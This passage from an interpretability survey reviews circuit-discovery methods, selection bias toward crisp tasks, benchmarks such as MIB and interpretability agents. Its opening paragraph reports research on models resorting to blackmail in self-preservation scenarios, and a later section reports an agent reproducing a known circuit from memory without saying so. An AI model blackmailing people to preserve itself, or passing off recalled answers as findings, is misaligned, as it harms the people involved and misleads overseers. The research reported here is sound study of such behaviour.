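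Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used resampling in *Thought Branches* to test whether the reasons a model gives affect what it does. In scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail, its sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether it did. They also found that inserting a sentence by hand had smaller and less stable effects than resampling until the model wrote a sentence of that kind itself. The model might never have written the inserted sentence at that point.

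Resampling handles the problem of many acceptable wordings by generating many of them. This takes a lot of compute, since a 100-sentence solution needs at least 10,000 continuations. It also needs an outcome that researchers can count, such as the answer 19 or an act of blackmail. It doesn't explain what happens inside the model when a sentence affects the outcome.

### What the stand-ins lose

In *"My Answer is C"*, Xinpeng Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the first token predicts the rest of a chat model's answer. They gave Llama 2 and Mistral models multiple-choice survey questions and compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the option chosen in the written answer. The two disagreed in more than 60% of cases for the worst-affected models. The mismatch persisted when the prompt told the model to begin with a letter.

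A chat model may be more likely to begin with "Sure" or "I" than with a letter, in which case the ranking of the letters is weak evidence of its eventual choice. Wu and Barez avoid this problem by ending their prompts with "Answer: (", so that the next token should be a letter. The resulting circuit explains the answer a model gives when it has to choose immediately. The 60% figure comes from opinion questions put to models released in 2023, so it is probably a poor guide to how often current models would change their answers to exam questions.

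Newer evidence shows that the mechanism can also differ when a model writes out its reasoning instead of answering directly. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) used activation patching on visual reasoning puzzles in Gemma 4 26B, a model that reads both images and text. A few heads accounted for almost the whole effect, and the same pattern appeared in six other models. Setting the three strongest heads in Gemma 4 26B to zero reduced the accuracy of its direct answers to chance, but accuracy returned to 100% when the model wrote out its reasoning first.

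By the usual standards, finding these three heads is a success for circuit analysis, because the model can't answer directly without them. But it can solve the same puzzles without them when it can write before answering. *Matching Object or Relation?* attributes this to a separate route through language. Another possibility is that writing gives the remaining heads more chances to do the same work, much as backup heads take over in IOI. In either case, a circuit for the immediate answer doesn't show how the model solves the problem when it reasons in text.

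The evidence from steering is more mixed. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky et al., 2024) built steering vectors from the model's activations at the answer letter of two-option questions. The vectors also changed the model's open-ended responses, so a multiple-choice version of a behaviour can capture something that carries over to free writing. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres et al., 2024) argued for testing in contexts closer to actual use and found that some interventions worked less well than earlier studies reported.

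### Which behaviours remain out of reach

Each approach replaces the single token with some other requirement, which limits the behaviours it can reach.

| Approach | Behaviours it reaches | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | Short answers with a fixed spelling, such as acronyms and sums | A right token at every step |
| First token | Refusing, or starting a citation | A predictable opening |
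| Multiple choice | Choosing between given answers | Options written in advance |
| Attribution graphs | Plans that show up in one word, such as a rhyme | Knowing which word to trace |
| Whole response | Verse, sycophancy and refusal | Two contrasting prompts and responses |
| Resampling | The steps of a chain of reasoning that change its result | An outcome that researchers can count |

Wu and Barez's claim that existing methods cover only single tokens is too strong, given the work on acronyms and refusal, but they still seem right that nobody has fully solved the problem. No approach in the table finds a circuit for an ordinary paragraph the way Wang and colleagues found one for "Mary". If a model explains a news story or gradually misleads someone over a long conversation, researchers may be able to trace a few of its words or find heads that change its tone. They can't yet identify which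 components produced the whole explanation or deception, or test a proposed circuit against the many other things the model might have written.

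## How typical are crisp behaviours of what a model computes?

The classic circuit studies explain crisp behaviours, which have a simple rule, a clear right answer and an obvious wrong one. Whether such behaviours are typical depends on what we want them to represent.

### What "representative" could mean

A collection of circuits could represent a model in several senses:

- **Predicted tokens:** Take a large sample of ordinary text and count every token the model predicts as one case. Frequent patterns dominate, and a comma counts as much as the answer to a hard question.
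- **Users' tasks:** Take a sample of what people ask a model to do. A single case may need thousands of tokens.
- **Kinds of mechanism:** List the different ways in which the model arrives at its predictions and count each one once, however rarely the model uses it.

How often a model uses a circuit can differ greatly from how much that circuit matters to users. Models close brackets constantly, but that is rarely why people use them. Many users ask about facts, but probably only a small share of the tokens in ordinary text complete a factual statement.

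How common crisp behaviours are among predicted tokens or mechanisms is relevant to whether researchers could ever reverse-engineer a whole model, and how common they are among tasks is relevant to concerns about deception. Circuit research is weakest on tasks, because most tasks need long answers. Most of the available evidence is about predicted tokens, because text is easy to sample.

### How selection misleads, with invented numbers

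Suppose that 5% of a model's behaviours are crisp and that 80% of these have small circuits. Call the other 95% vague, and suppose that 10% of them have small circuits. All these numbers are invented. The share of all behaviours with small circuits is then:

5% × 80% + 95% × 10% = 4% + 9.5% = 13.5%

Now suppose that researchers draw 90% of their cases from the crisp group. Their literature would report small circuits for:

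90% × 80% + 10% × 10% = 72% + 1% = 73%

The gap comes entirely from the researchers' choice of behaviours, so it would exist even if every one of those circuits were correct and they had published all their failures.

We can also infer very little about the size of the gap from the 73%. Only one of the invented numbers varies in the table, the share of vague behaviours that have small circuits.

| Vague behaviours with small circuits | All behaviours with small circuits | What the literature would report |
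|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5% | 73% |
| 60% | 61% | 78% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |

The true share rises almost sixfold from the top row to the bottom one, but the reported share rises by only seven percentage points. So even if we knew exactly how often circuit studies succeed, we would learn little about vague behaviours. To learn about those, we need to study behaviours that weren't picked for being easy.

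### Tokens that need one skill and tokens that need many

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to think about everything a model has learned. They started from the puzzle that average loss falls smoothly as models grow, yet particular abilities can appear suddenly. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual next token.

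Their hypothesis is that models learn discrete units, which they call quanta. Each quantum is a skill or a piece of knowledge that a model either has or lacks, and larger models learn more of them, starting with the most useful. If some quanta are used far more often than others, many sudden gains average out to a smooth curve. The smooth curves that researchers observe would follow from this pattern of use:

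share of predictions that use the k-th most common quantum ∝ 1 / k^(1 + α)

Here α is the rate at which average loss falls with model size. Michaud and colleagues measured it as about 0.083 in the Pythia models, which implies a very long tail of rare quanta. If every prediction used exactly one quantum and the formula held exactly, the 1,000 most common quanta would cover only about 46% of predictions, and the most common million about 70%. On this view, a few dozen well-understood behaviours would leave most of ordinary text unexplained, even if every other quantum were just as crisp.

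Most predictions probably depend on more than one quantum. Borrowing terms from genetics, Michaud and colleagues call a token monogenic if predicting it depends on a single quantum and polygenic if it depends on several. To tell the two apart, they recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens for Pythia models of different sizes. The loss on a monogenic token should drop once, at the size where models learn the relevant quantum. They found such tokens, but more typically the loss improved at several sizes, which suggests that most tokens are polygenic.

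If so, a circuit for one skill usually explains only part of a prediction. Even indirect object identification (IOI) seems to need two skills, because the model has to predict both that a name comes next and which name it is.

The evidence for this is indirect, since it comes from loss curves and not from inside any model. Michaud and colleagues also trained only one model of each size, so some of the sudden drops could be noise. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and accept that it may be simpler to treat learning as smooth. In that case there would be no list of units to sample from, and the share of a model's behaviours that have small circuits would have no definite value.

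They also found that losses close to zero are by far the most common, so models often predict the correct token with near certainty. But these tokens add little to the average loss. Most of it comes from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits, which means the model gave them a probability between about 3% and 0.1%. Circuit studies that keep only correct answers leave out these tokens, where a model has the most to learn.

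### Behaviours that nobody chose

Michaud and colleagues also tried to list a model's skills automatically. For each token, they computed the gradient of the loss, which indicates how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect its prediction of that token. If two tokens have similar gradients, the model probably uses the same weights to predict them. Using the smallest Pythia model, they sorted 10,000 tokens into 400 clusters by gradient similarity. Many of the clusters, though not all, matched a coherent skill, such as continuing a numbered list.

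Michaud and colleagues reintroduced selection at this stage by clustering only tokens on which the model's loss was below 0.1 nats, meaning that it gave the right token a probability above about 90%. An average IOI prompt would be excluded, since GPT-2 small gives the right name a probability of 49%, a loss of about 0.7. The method also puts each token in one cluster, which treats it as monogenic. They call this assumption likely unrealistic, and it conflicts with what they found about most tokens.

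Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, went further and found circuits for thousands of clusters, starting from raw text. They built the circuits from features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that represent a model's activations using a few active units from a very large set. The results included features for induction and for succession (continuing an ordered series), which researchers had already studied with hand-picked prompts. This suggests that at least some of the hand-picked behaviours are part of what models do with ordinary text.

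But finding thousands of circuits does not mean having thousands of explanations. Marks and colleagues describe evaluating their clusters and circuits as an important open problem. They also show two clusters that each seemed to represent one mechanism until the circuits revealed a union of several. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) follows their clustering procedure and retains the loss filter, keeping only correctly predicted tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats.

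The largest search of this kind doesn't filter by confidence. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, they estimated which MLP neurons most influenced the next token. They then linked neurons that often appeared together and split the resulting network into groups of up to 128.

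They tested these groups on another ten million prompts. A group explains a set of layers on a prompt if it meets all of these conditions:

- Removing the group changes the model's prediction substantially.
- Removing nearly all the MLP neurons in those layers also changes it substantially, so the layers matter for this prompt.
- Removing nearly all the other neurons in those layers, but keeping the group, changes it very little.

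"Nearly all" allows for a handful of neurons that are important on a large share of prompts, which always stay in place.

One of the groups has six neurons, each in a different layer, and makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. On a random sample of prompts that end in "an", removing the six neurons produced a median KL divergence of 4.99 from the model's normal prediction. Removing all of the 86,016 neurons in those layers except these six and four of the permanent neurons produced a divergence of only 0.053.

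At least one group explained at least one layer on 10.3% of the prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. For twelve or more layers, the figure was 3.3%. These results are our closest real counterpart to the 13.5% in the invented example, because nobody chose the behaviours for being easy to explain.

However, the figures don't measure quite the same thing. The 10.3% is generous because it involves explaining only one layer's MLP, with the attention heads left intact, which is far less than explaining a prediction. It is also strict in two ways. Shilov and colleagues looked only at the last token of each prompt, so they would miss neurons that work together across positions. A prompt also fails if the model can do without the layers they tested, even though its computation could still be compact. The sample was also partly selected, because they added 500,000 prompts aimed at behaviours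 already known to rely on few neurons.

Shilov and colleagues then had a language model sort some of the groups by what they do. The table shows each kind's share of these groups and of the prompts they explain.

| Kind of behaviour | Share of groups | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing a particular token | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
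| Topic | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Completing a word | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

The two columns roughly correspond to counts by mechanism and by predicted token, and for grammar they differ by a factor of five. Retrieval and computation, where factual recall and arithmetic presumably belong, has a small share in both columns. Most of the compact groups perform narrow tasks, such as completing "each other" or making the word "fraction" less likely. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad, but only extensive mislabelling would reverse this pattern.

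### The quarter of prompts that gave insight

Anthropic's attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on a quarter of the prompts researchers tried, though Lindsey and colleagues said the share was difficult to quantify precisely. The researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, so the figure isn't a success rate in the usual sense. If they mostly tried prompts that looked promising, the share for ordinary text would be lower.

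"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" calls its published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample" shaped by the limits of the tools. Even in those cases, the researchers think they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. They found features for planned words in about half of the rhyming poems they studied. In the rest, either the model didn't plan or the transcoder failed to capture the plan, and they couldn't tell which.

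Lindsey and colleagues' most consistent finding was that the computation was complex even for simple prompts. In the successful cases, they found several pathways working in parallel for almost every prompt. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "basketball" both through features specific to Jordan and through a general pathway that favours any sport. Many of the active features were what they call "boring", such as those that only register that a prompt is about numbers. The model needs these features, but they don't help explain how it picks one answer over another.

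### One method on crisp and less crisp tasks

Wu and Barez make a more direct comparison by applying the same search method to IOI and to exam questions. On IOI, a circuit with 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections (3.1%) recovered about 65% of the model's performance. On multiple-choice questions about astronomy, circuits in Llama-3.2-1B needed about 100,000 connections, or 25.9% of the model, to outperform randomly chosen connections.

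The comparison changes the model and the number of prompts behind each circuit as well as the task, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the model spreads its work on exam questions over a large part of the network. The IOI circuit came from averaging over many prompts, while each astronomy circuit explains a single question. When Wu and Barez searched for a separate circuit for each IOI prompt, 1,000 connections recovered less than 50% on average. They attribute this to noise in single-prompt estimates, which averaging reduces, and to the method, which scores connections one at a time and ignores how they combine.

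To separate the two explanations, they improved the search. They had noticed that a circuit found from a question's original wording could fail while one found from a paraphrase succeeded, so they kept the best of ten circuits for each exam question. This method recovered about 60% with 5,000 connections (1.3%), while the standard method needed about 200,000 (51.7%) to do as well. The computation therefore appeared about 40 times smaller, though the model and the questions had not changed.

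The result was weaker in a larger model, Llama-3-8B. There, the improved search recovered about 40% with 5,000 connections (0.3% of the total), and the standard method recovered less than that even with 300,000.

Reproducing one answer to one question is also easier than finding a mechanism that works for many. Wu and Barez looked for a common mechanism only on IOI. For one prompt, they compared the circuit for the whole task, the circuit from the original wording and five circuits from other wordings, each with 500 connections. All seven shared 66 connections, which suggests a common core, but IOI is the task where we'd most expect to find one. The exam questions aren't a random sample of users' tasks either. They come from subjects in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores at least 95%, and the answer is always one letter.

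The table lists three questions that break the usual formula, including the marketing question with a faithfulness of 2.15 (question A). Scores are the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones.

| Question | Model | Model on corrupted prompt | Circuit | Usual faithfulness | Revised faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0 |
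| B | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0 |

On question A, the problem is the model's tiny gain over the corrupted prompt. On question B, the model does better without the question, so its gain is negative and a circuit that does worse than the model scores above 1. On question C, the model favours the right letter even without the question, perhaps because it is biased toward certain positions in the list. The circuit does worse than the model does without the question, so its score is negative.

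Wu and Barez's revised formula measures how far the circuit is from the model in either direction:

revised faithfulness = 1 − |model score − circuit score| / |model score − corrupted score|

Any result below 0 counts as 0.

### Arithmetic: a crisp answer from many rules

Arithmetic looks like the ideal crisp behaviour, since every sum has one right answer and children learn a short procedure for finding it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) chose their prompts in the classic way, using bare calculations such as "226 − 68 =". For Llama 3 8B, the numbers and the result had to be between 0 and 1,000 so that each was a single token, and they kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. Their circuit had a faithfulness of 96%. In it, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLPs in the second half of the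 model raise the score of the answer.

Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in each of those MLPs follow simple rules, and they found no procedure for subtraction. One neuron activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to a number's size or to whether it is even. Each rule contributes a little, and together they make 158 the most probable answer to 226 − 68. They call this a "bag of heuristics", and matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator to at least one rule.

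To test this account, they removed all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and by less on other prompts. The model still got many of the affected prompts right because other rules supported the answer.

The researchers defined the rule types themselves, from patterns they could recognise, and they accept that this builds human categories into the result. They also studied only models that read several digits as one token, and models that read digit by digit may work differently.

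In the invented example, arithmetic would count as a crisp behaviour with a small circuit, since 200 neurons are only about 1.5% of a layer. But nobody could write this circuit as the short procedure that people would expect. So even when studies of crisp behaviours find small circuits, the mechanisms need not be simple.

Later work found more order in addition. Shilov and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues that identified 28 neurons in a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B that carry out base-10 addition. The model also uses these neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours, and they fall into groups that track repeating numerical patterns of different lengths. The bag of heuristics and this mechanism may describe overlapping neurons, with the first sorting them individually and the second examining what they compute together. Nikankin and colleagues had already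 argued that repeating patterns were only part of a wider collection of rules, so finding these 28 neurons doesn't establish how much of arithmetic is orderly.

### Copy suppression: a head that made sense on ordinary text

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small presented the opposite problem, because its purpose is hard to see on IOI prompts, where it lowers the logit of the correct name. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the head on OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data, and found that its main function there is copy suppression.

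Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love", which has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the right continuation, "war", more likely. On average, this kind of suppression improves the model's predictions.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything it does except copy suppression. They compared the effect with that of removing the head's direct contribution to the output altogether:

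share explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression left / divergence with the whole contribution removed)

The result was 76.9%. In a sample from the 5% of completions on which the head mattered most, 80% were cases of copy suppression.

The head looked harmful in IOI because of the templates. The right answer there is always a name from earlier in the sentence, so a head that suppresses copying always does damage. More prompts from the same templates would have given the same impression. The same mechanism explains 39% of the circuit's self-repair, because head 10.7 and its counterpart 11.10 have less to suppress when researchers remove the heads that copy "Mary".

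McDougall and colleagues studied what one component does across ordinary text, so they didn't need a template or a chosen wrong answer. But they still had to select the component. They explained one attention head out of 144, and it was easier to study than a head that works through others because most of its effect goes directly to the output. They also didn't explain exactly when the head becomes active or how strongly.

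### Is most behaviour diffuse, or are the tools weak?

Small circuits are harder to find outside crisp tasks. This may be because most behaviour is diffuse, meaning that the model spreads it thinly over many components, or because the tools are too weak to find compact mechanisms that exist.

The exam questions favour weak tools, because a better search found much smaller circuits in the same model. Shilov and colleagues saw a similar but smaller effect, as their coverage depended on a setting that controls how finely they split the network of neurons. The best single setting covered 5.7% of prompts, and pooling six settings raised this to 10.3%. They stress that failing to find a group doesn't show that none exists, and that their coverage isn't an upper limit. Their method also finds frequent behaviours more easily, so it may miss compact but rare mechanisms.

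Michaud and colleagues' evidence that most tokens are polygenic is harder to attribute to weak circuit tools, because they didn't use any. The parallel pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku are also hard to attribute to weak tools, because they come from the prompts on which the method worked. Weak tools could explain why a graph is uninterpretable, but not why an interpretable graph contains several routes to the same answer.

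These findings are compatible if a typical prediction draws on many mechanisms, many of them compact. The head that suppresses copying is compact and takes part in many kinds of predictions, but it fully explains almost none of them. The neurons behind "an" are similar, because they restrict the next word without choosing it. On this reading, the small circuits in the literature are fairly typical parts of a model's computation, but such circuits rarely explain a whole prediction. IOI would then be unusual mainly because its templates and score hold nearly everything else constant.

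This is the most plausible reading for ordinary text, though it rests on a few studies that use different units and define an explanation differently. We can't yet say even this much about the longer tasks people give models. The searches over ordinary text explain one next token at a time, and the exam questions, which come closest to a real request, have single-letter answers.

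## Have a few tasks become the yardstick for the tools?

The obvious way to show that a new tool for finding circuits works is to try it on a behaviour with a published circuit. The classic tasks have therefore become tests for the tools, so the bias towards easy behaviours can also affect which tools researchers trust.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) set the pattern for later tools. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*) automated only the patching stage of a circuit study, so researchers still choose the behaviour, the prompts, the score and the units. ACDC works backwards from the output, replacing each edge's activation with its value from a corrupted prompt. If this raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge.

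Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on five tasks with known circuits: indirect object identification (IOI), greater-than, a Python documentation task, and two tiny transformers compiled from known programs. For each edge, they checked whether ACDC and the published circuit both included it. In the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Human researchers had already found all 68, which covered all five component types in the published circuit.

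When ACDC used the logit difference on IOI, it missed the heads that lower the right answer's logit. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) nevertheless reports that ACDC rediscovered "complete circuits" for IOI and greater-than, which is more than Conmy and colleagues claimed.

To speed up the search, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced each patch with an estimate:

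effect of patching an edge ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) × sensitivity of the score to that activation

Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every edge at once, using two forward passes and a backward pass that calculates the sensitivities. Syed and colleagues tested it on IOI, greater-than and the Python task, and it matched the published circuits better than ACDC on two of the three.

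This is odd because the estimates were poor. On the Python task, they correlated only weakly with the true effects of patching (R² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice as large. Syed and colleagues called the overall result surprising. Possible explanations are that ACDC's edge-by-edge deletion introduces its own errors, or that the published circuits are too rough to rank two methods reliably.

### A benchmark with new questions and the same kind of answer

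Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a broader test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its circuit-finding part has four tasks:

- **IOI:** 40,000 prompts with names that are single tokens in every model tested.
- **Arithmetic:** about 75,000 additions and subtractions of numbers with up to two digits.
- **Colour questions:** 260 multiple-choice questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?"
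- **Science questions:** about 7,500 grade-school multiple-choice questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), in an easy and a hard set.

Mueller and colleagues deliberately chose both well-studied tasks (IOI and arithmetic) and less-studied ones (the multiple-choice tasks). They warned that repeatedly studying the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions", where methods improve on those tasks but not in general. They also kept a private test set, which for IOI contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

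MIB mostly compares circuits with the model itself, which avoids the need for a published circuit. For each method, Mueller and colleagues build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and measure the faithfulness of each using the logit difference. They then calculate two summary scores:

- **Circuit performance ratio (CPR):** the average faithfulness across circuit sizes. Higher is better, even if the circuit outperforms the model.
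- **Circuit-model distance (CMD):** the average gap between the faithfulness and 1, in either direction. Zero is best.

The new tasks broaden the subject matter, but every answer is still one token with a specific wrong alternative. Tokenization again limited the choice of models, so Mueller and colleagues left Gemma and Qwen out of arithmetic. GPT-2 small got only 6% of the colour questions right, so the benchmark uses it only for IOI. IOI is the only task on which the benchmark compares all four of its language models.

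### The same tasks in 2026

In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) validated a new method on IOI, subject-verb agreement and multiple choice, which they call standard benchmarks. They took the IOI and multiple-choice prompts from MIB and used its two scores. They propose that when a model processes an answer token alone, the vector it computes contains traces of the components that would produce that answer. They run "Paris" and "Rome" through the model separately and subtract one vector from the other. They then look for components whose outputs differ in that direction between a prompt about France and one about Italy.

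Saurez and colleagues report that this method recovers circuits about as well as methods that use gradients. But it starts from one right and one wrong answer token, so it builds in the format of the classic tasks used to test it. They also assume that the same components identify the recipient whatever the names are. Stability across names is much weaker than stability across sentence structures, and circuits have often failed to transfer between structures.

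The May 2026 audit *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* used IOI because it "has the right shape". IOI offers an easily scored answer, a mix of right and wrong completions, and a published circuit to compare with. The audit covered 300 prompts with eight different objects. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone gives "the keys" (93.3%), but on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%).

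In the audit, a prompt counted as correct only if the model's first word was the right name. The audit's overall accuracy of 79.7% therefore isn't comparable with the 99.3% in the original IOI study, where the right name only had to outscore the wrong one. The model may often continue "the keys to" with a thing, as in "the keys to the house", which the logit difference doesn't measure. Whatever the cause, prompts that researchers treat as interchangeable can differ greatly in difficulty.

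*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) tests a new search method on IOI, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, induction, entity tracking (recalling which object is in which box) and MIB. It uses GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and scores every task by the logit difference at the last position. One of its new measures penalises a circuit if removing it also damages other tasks, but those tasks come from the same list, so damage to ordinary writing would not count.

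### Why test on known answers?

As Nanda argued, an understood circuit lets researchers see what a new technique misses. Without such a circuit, they have no independent way to check the edges a tool returns.

*Slaying the Hydra* uses the known IOI circuit to check a patching method. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the name movers and their backups separately, the backups scored 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14. They could recognise this ranking as misleading because the circuit was already known, but without that earlier work it might have seemed reasonable. Their method holds some later components at their original values so that they can't compensate. This raised the score of the name movers to 1.16 and lowered that of the backups to 0.60.

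This defence is weaker when researchers use a known circuit to grade tools edge by edge, because that circuit is incomplete. Conmy and colleagues think the published circuits probably include unnecessary edges and omit important ones, and the IOI circuit does leave out heads that help explain GPT-2 small's errors. A tool that found one of these heads would get a lower score for it.

The greater-than task shows how hard it can be to interpret a disagreement. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small, following Anthropic's method for attribution graphs. They chose greater-than because its circuit was well characterised and relies heavily on MLPs. They picked influential features from one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", then measured how those features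 affected each possible answer for about 100 start years.

The results partly agreed with the 2023 account, as many influential features raised later years and lowered earlier ones. But the most influential feature for the answer "18" mainly favoured years above 60, almost regardless of the start year, so it would favour 62 even after 1790. Another feature affected the answer only when the start year was 11. Others raised even numbers after odd ones, or multiples of five. One fairly influential feature favoured low years, the opposite of what the task requires.

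Goodfire described this picture as somewhat less clean than the original, but still thought the results validated the tool. The extra features could be artefacts of the transcoder, or of choosing features from a single prompt, which Goodfire lists as a limitation. They could also be real parts of the computation that the 2023 study missed. Goodfire noted that some resemble the heuristics Anthropic found for adding numbers. We can't use the greater-than task to tell which explanation is right, because its circuit is only partly understood.

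### Do the rankings carry over?

MIB offers some evidence on whether a method that does well on IOI also does well on other tasks. The table gives the circuit-model distance for Llama-3.1-8B (lower is better). The integrated-gradient methods refine edge attribution patching by taking several small steps between the corrupted and clean values.

| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Colour questions | Science, easy | Science, hard |
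|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Edge attribution patching with averages | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Random edges | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

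Scoring edges beats scoring whole components on every task, and both beat random selection. The ranking among the best methods changes between tasks. Three of them tie at 0.01 on IOI, but on the hard science questions they range from 0.18 to 0.37, and the simplest of the three does best. The version that uses averages is clearly behind on IOI but comes second on the hard questions. So IOI can be used to identify a bad method, but in this model the task is too easy to show differences among the good ones.

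The ranking also depends on the model. Patching every edge exactly gave the best IOI score in GPT-2 small (0.02), but a poor one in Qwen-2.5 (0.49). Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to solve IOI with a circuit they had specified in advance, and exact patching did worse than random at identifying that circuit's edges. They suspect this is partly because the method is so slow that they could run it on only a few examples.

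*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used MIB, in which three teams entered circuit-finding methods. On a measure where lower is better, one method scored 0.01 on IOI in Llama but 0.45 on the colour questions, where plain edge attribution patching scored 0.09. The method's circuits tended to outperform the model, which this measure penalises. It did well on the colour questions in Gemma and Qwen, so the task alone doesn't explain its poor score in Llama. Another method scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small and 0.57 on IOI in Qwen.

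The published results include no score for any competing method on the hard science questions, the task furthest from the classic studies. Every task in MIB also has a one-token answer, so even a ranking that held on all of them wouldn't show which method to use for longer text.

### Agents that already know the circuit

Researchers have begun to use language models as agents that interpret other models, and they need a way to test these agents too. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of a known circuit and 20 example prompts, and asked it to work out what each component does. The agent could look at attention patterns, patch activations and convert intermediate vectors into predicted tokens. After each round of experiments, it proposed three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments.

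Haklay and colleagues tested an agent on six circuits from earlier studies: IOI in two models, greater-than, acronyms, entity tracking, and a task about the colours of objects. GPT-5 judged which of the human researchers' descriptions best matched each of the agent's. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component analysis. It seemed competitive with the human experts, but so did a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of results and answered once.

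They then asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, without letting it run any experiments. Claude listed the heads by number and described their functions. The name-mover, S-inhibition and induction heads it listed match the published circuit. It also named all three duplicate-token heads, but added two that the original study doesn't put in that class. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit.

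An agent that reproduces the IOI circuit may be repeating what it read in training. This was easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task and mostly avoided the original paper's terms. For other tasks, it could often guess a plausible mechanism without any evidence. Haklay and colleagues point out that the small number of well-studied tasks makes both problems worse.

Memory doesn't fully explain the agent's performance, however. When its experimental results were mixed with scrambled ones, in proportions up to 100%, its accuracy on IOI barely changed at lower levels of noise but fell substantially once more than 70% of each result was scrambled. An agent working purely from memory would have been largely unaffected.

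Some disagreements also came from the human descriptions. An earlier study classified head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but on 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the preceding token only 42% of the time.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published explanation. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the human researchers' groups for IOI scored 0.21 and random groups scored −0.28. For acronyms, the agent's best grouping scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the published one. To check that the swap test was meaningful, they compared its scores with how well the agent's groups matched the published ones. The two measures agreed to some extent on four of the five tasks, but not on IOI in Pythia-160M.
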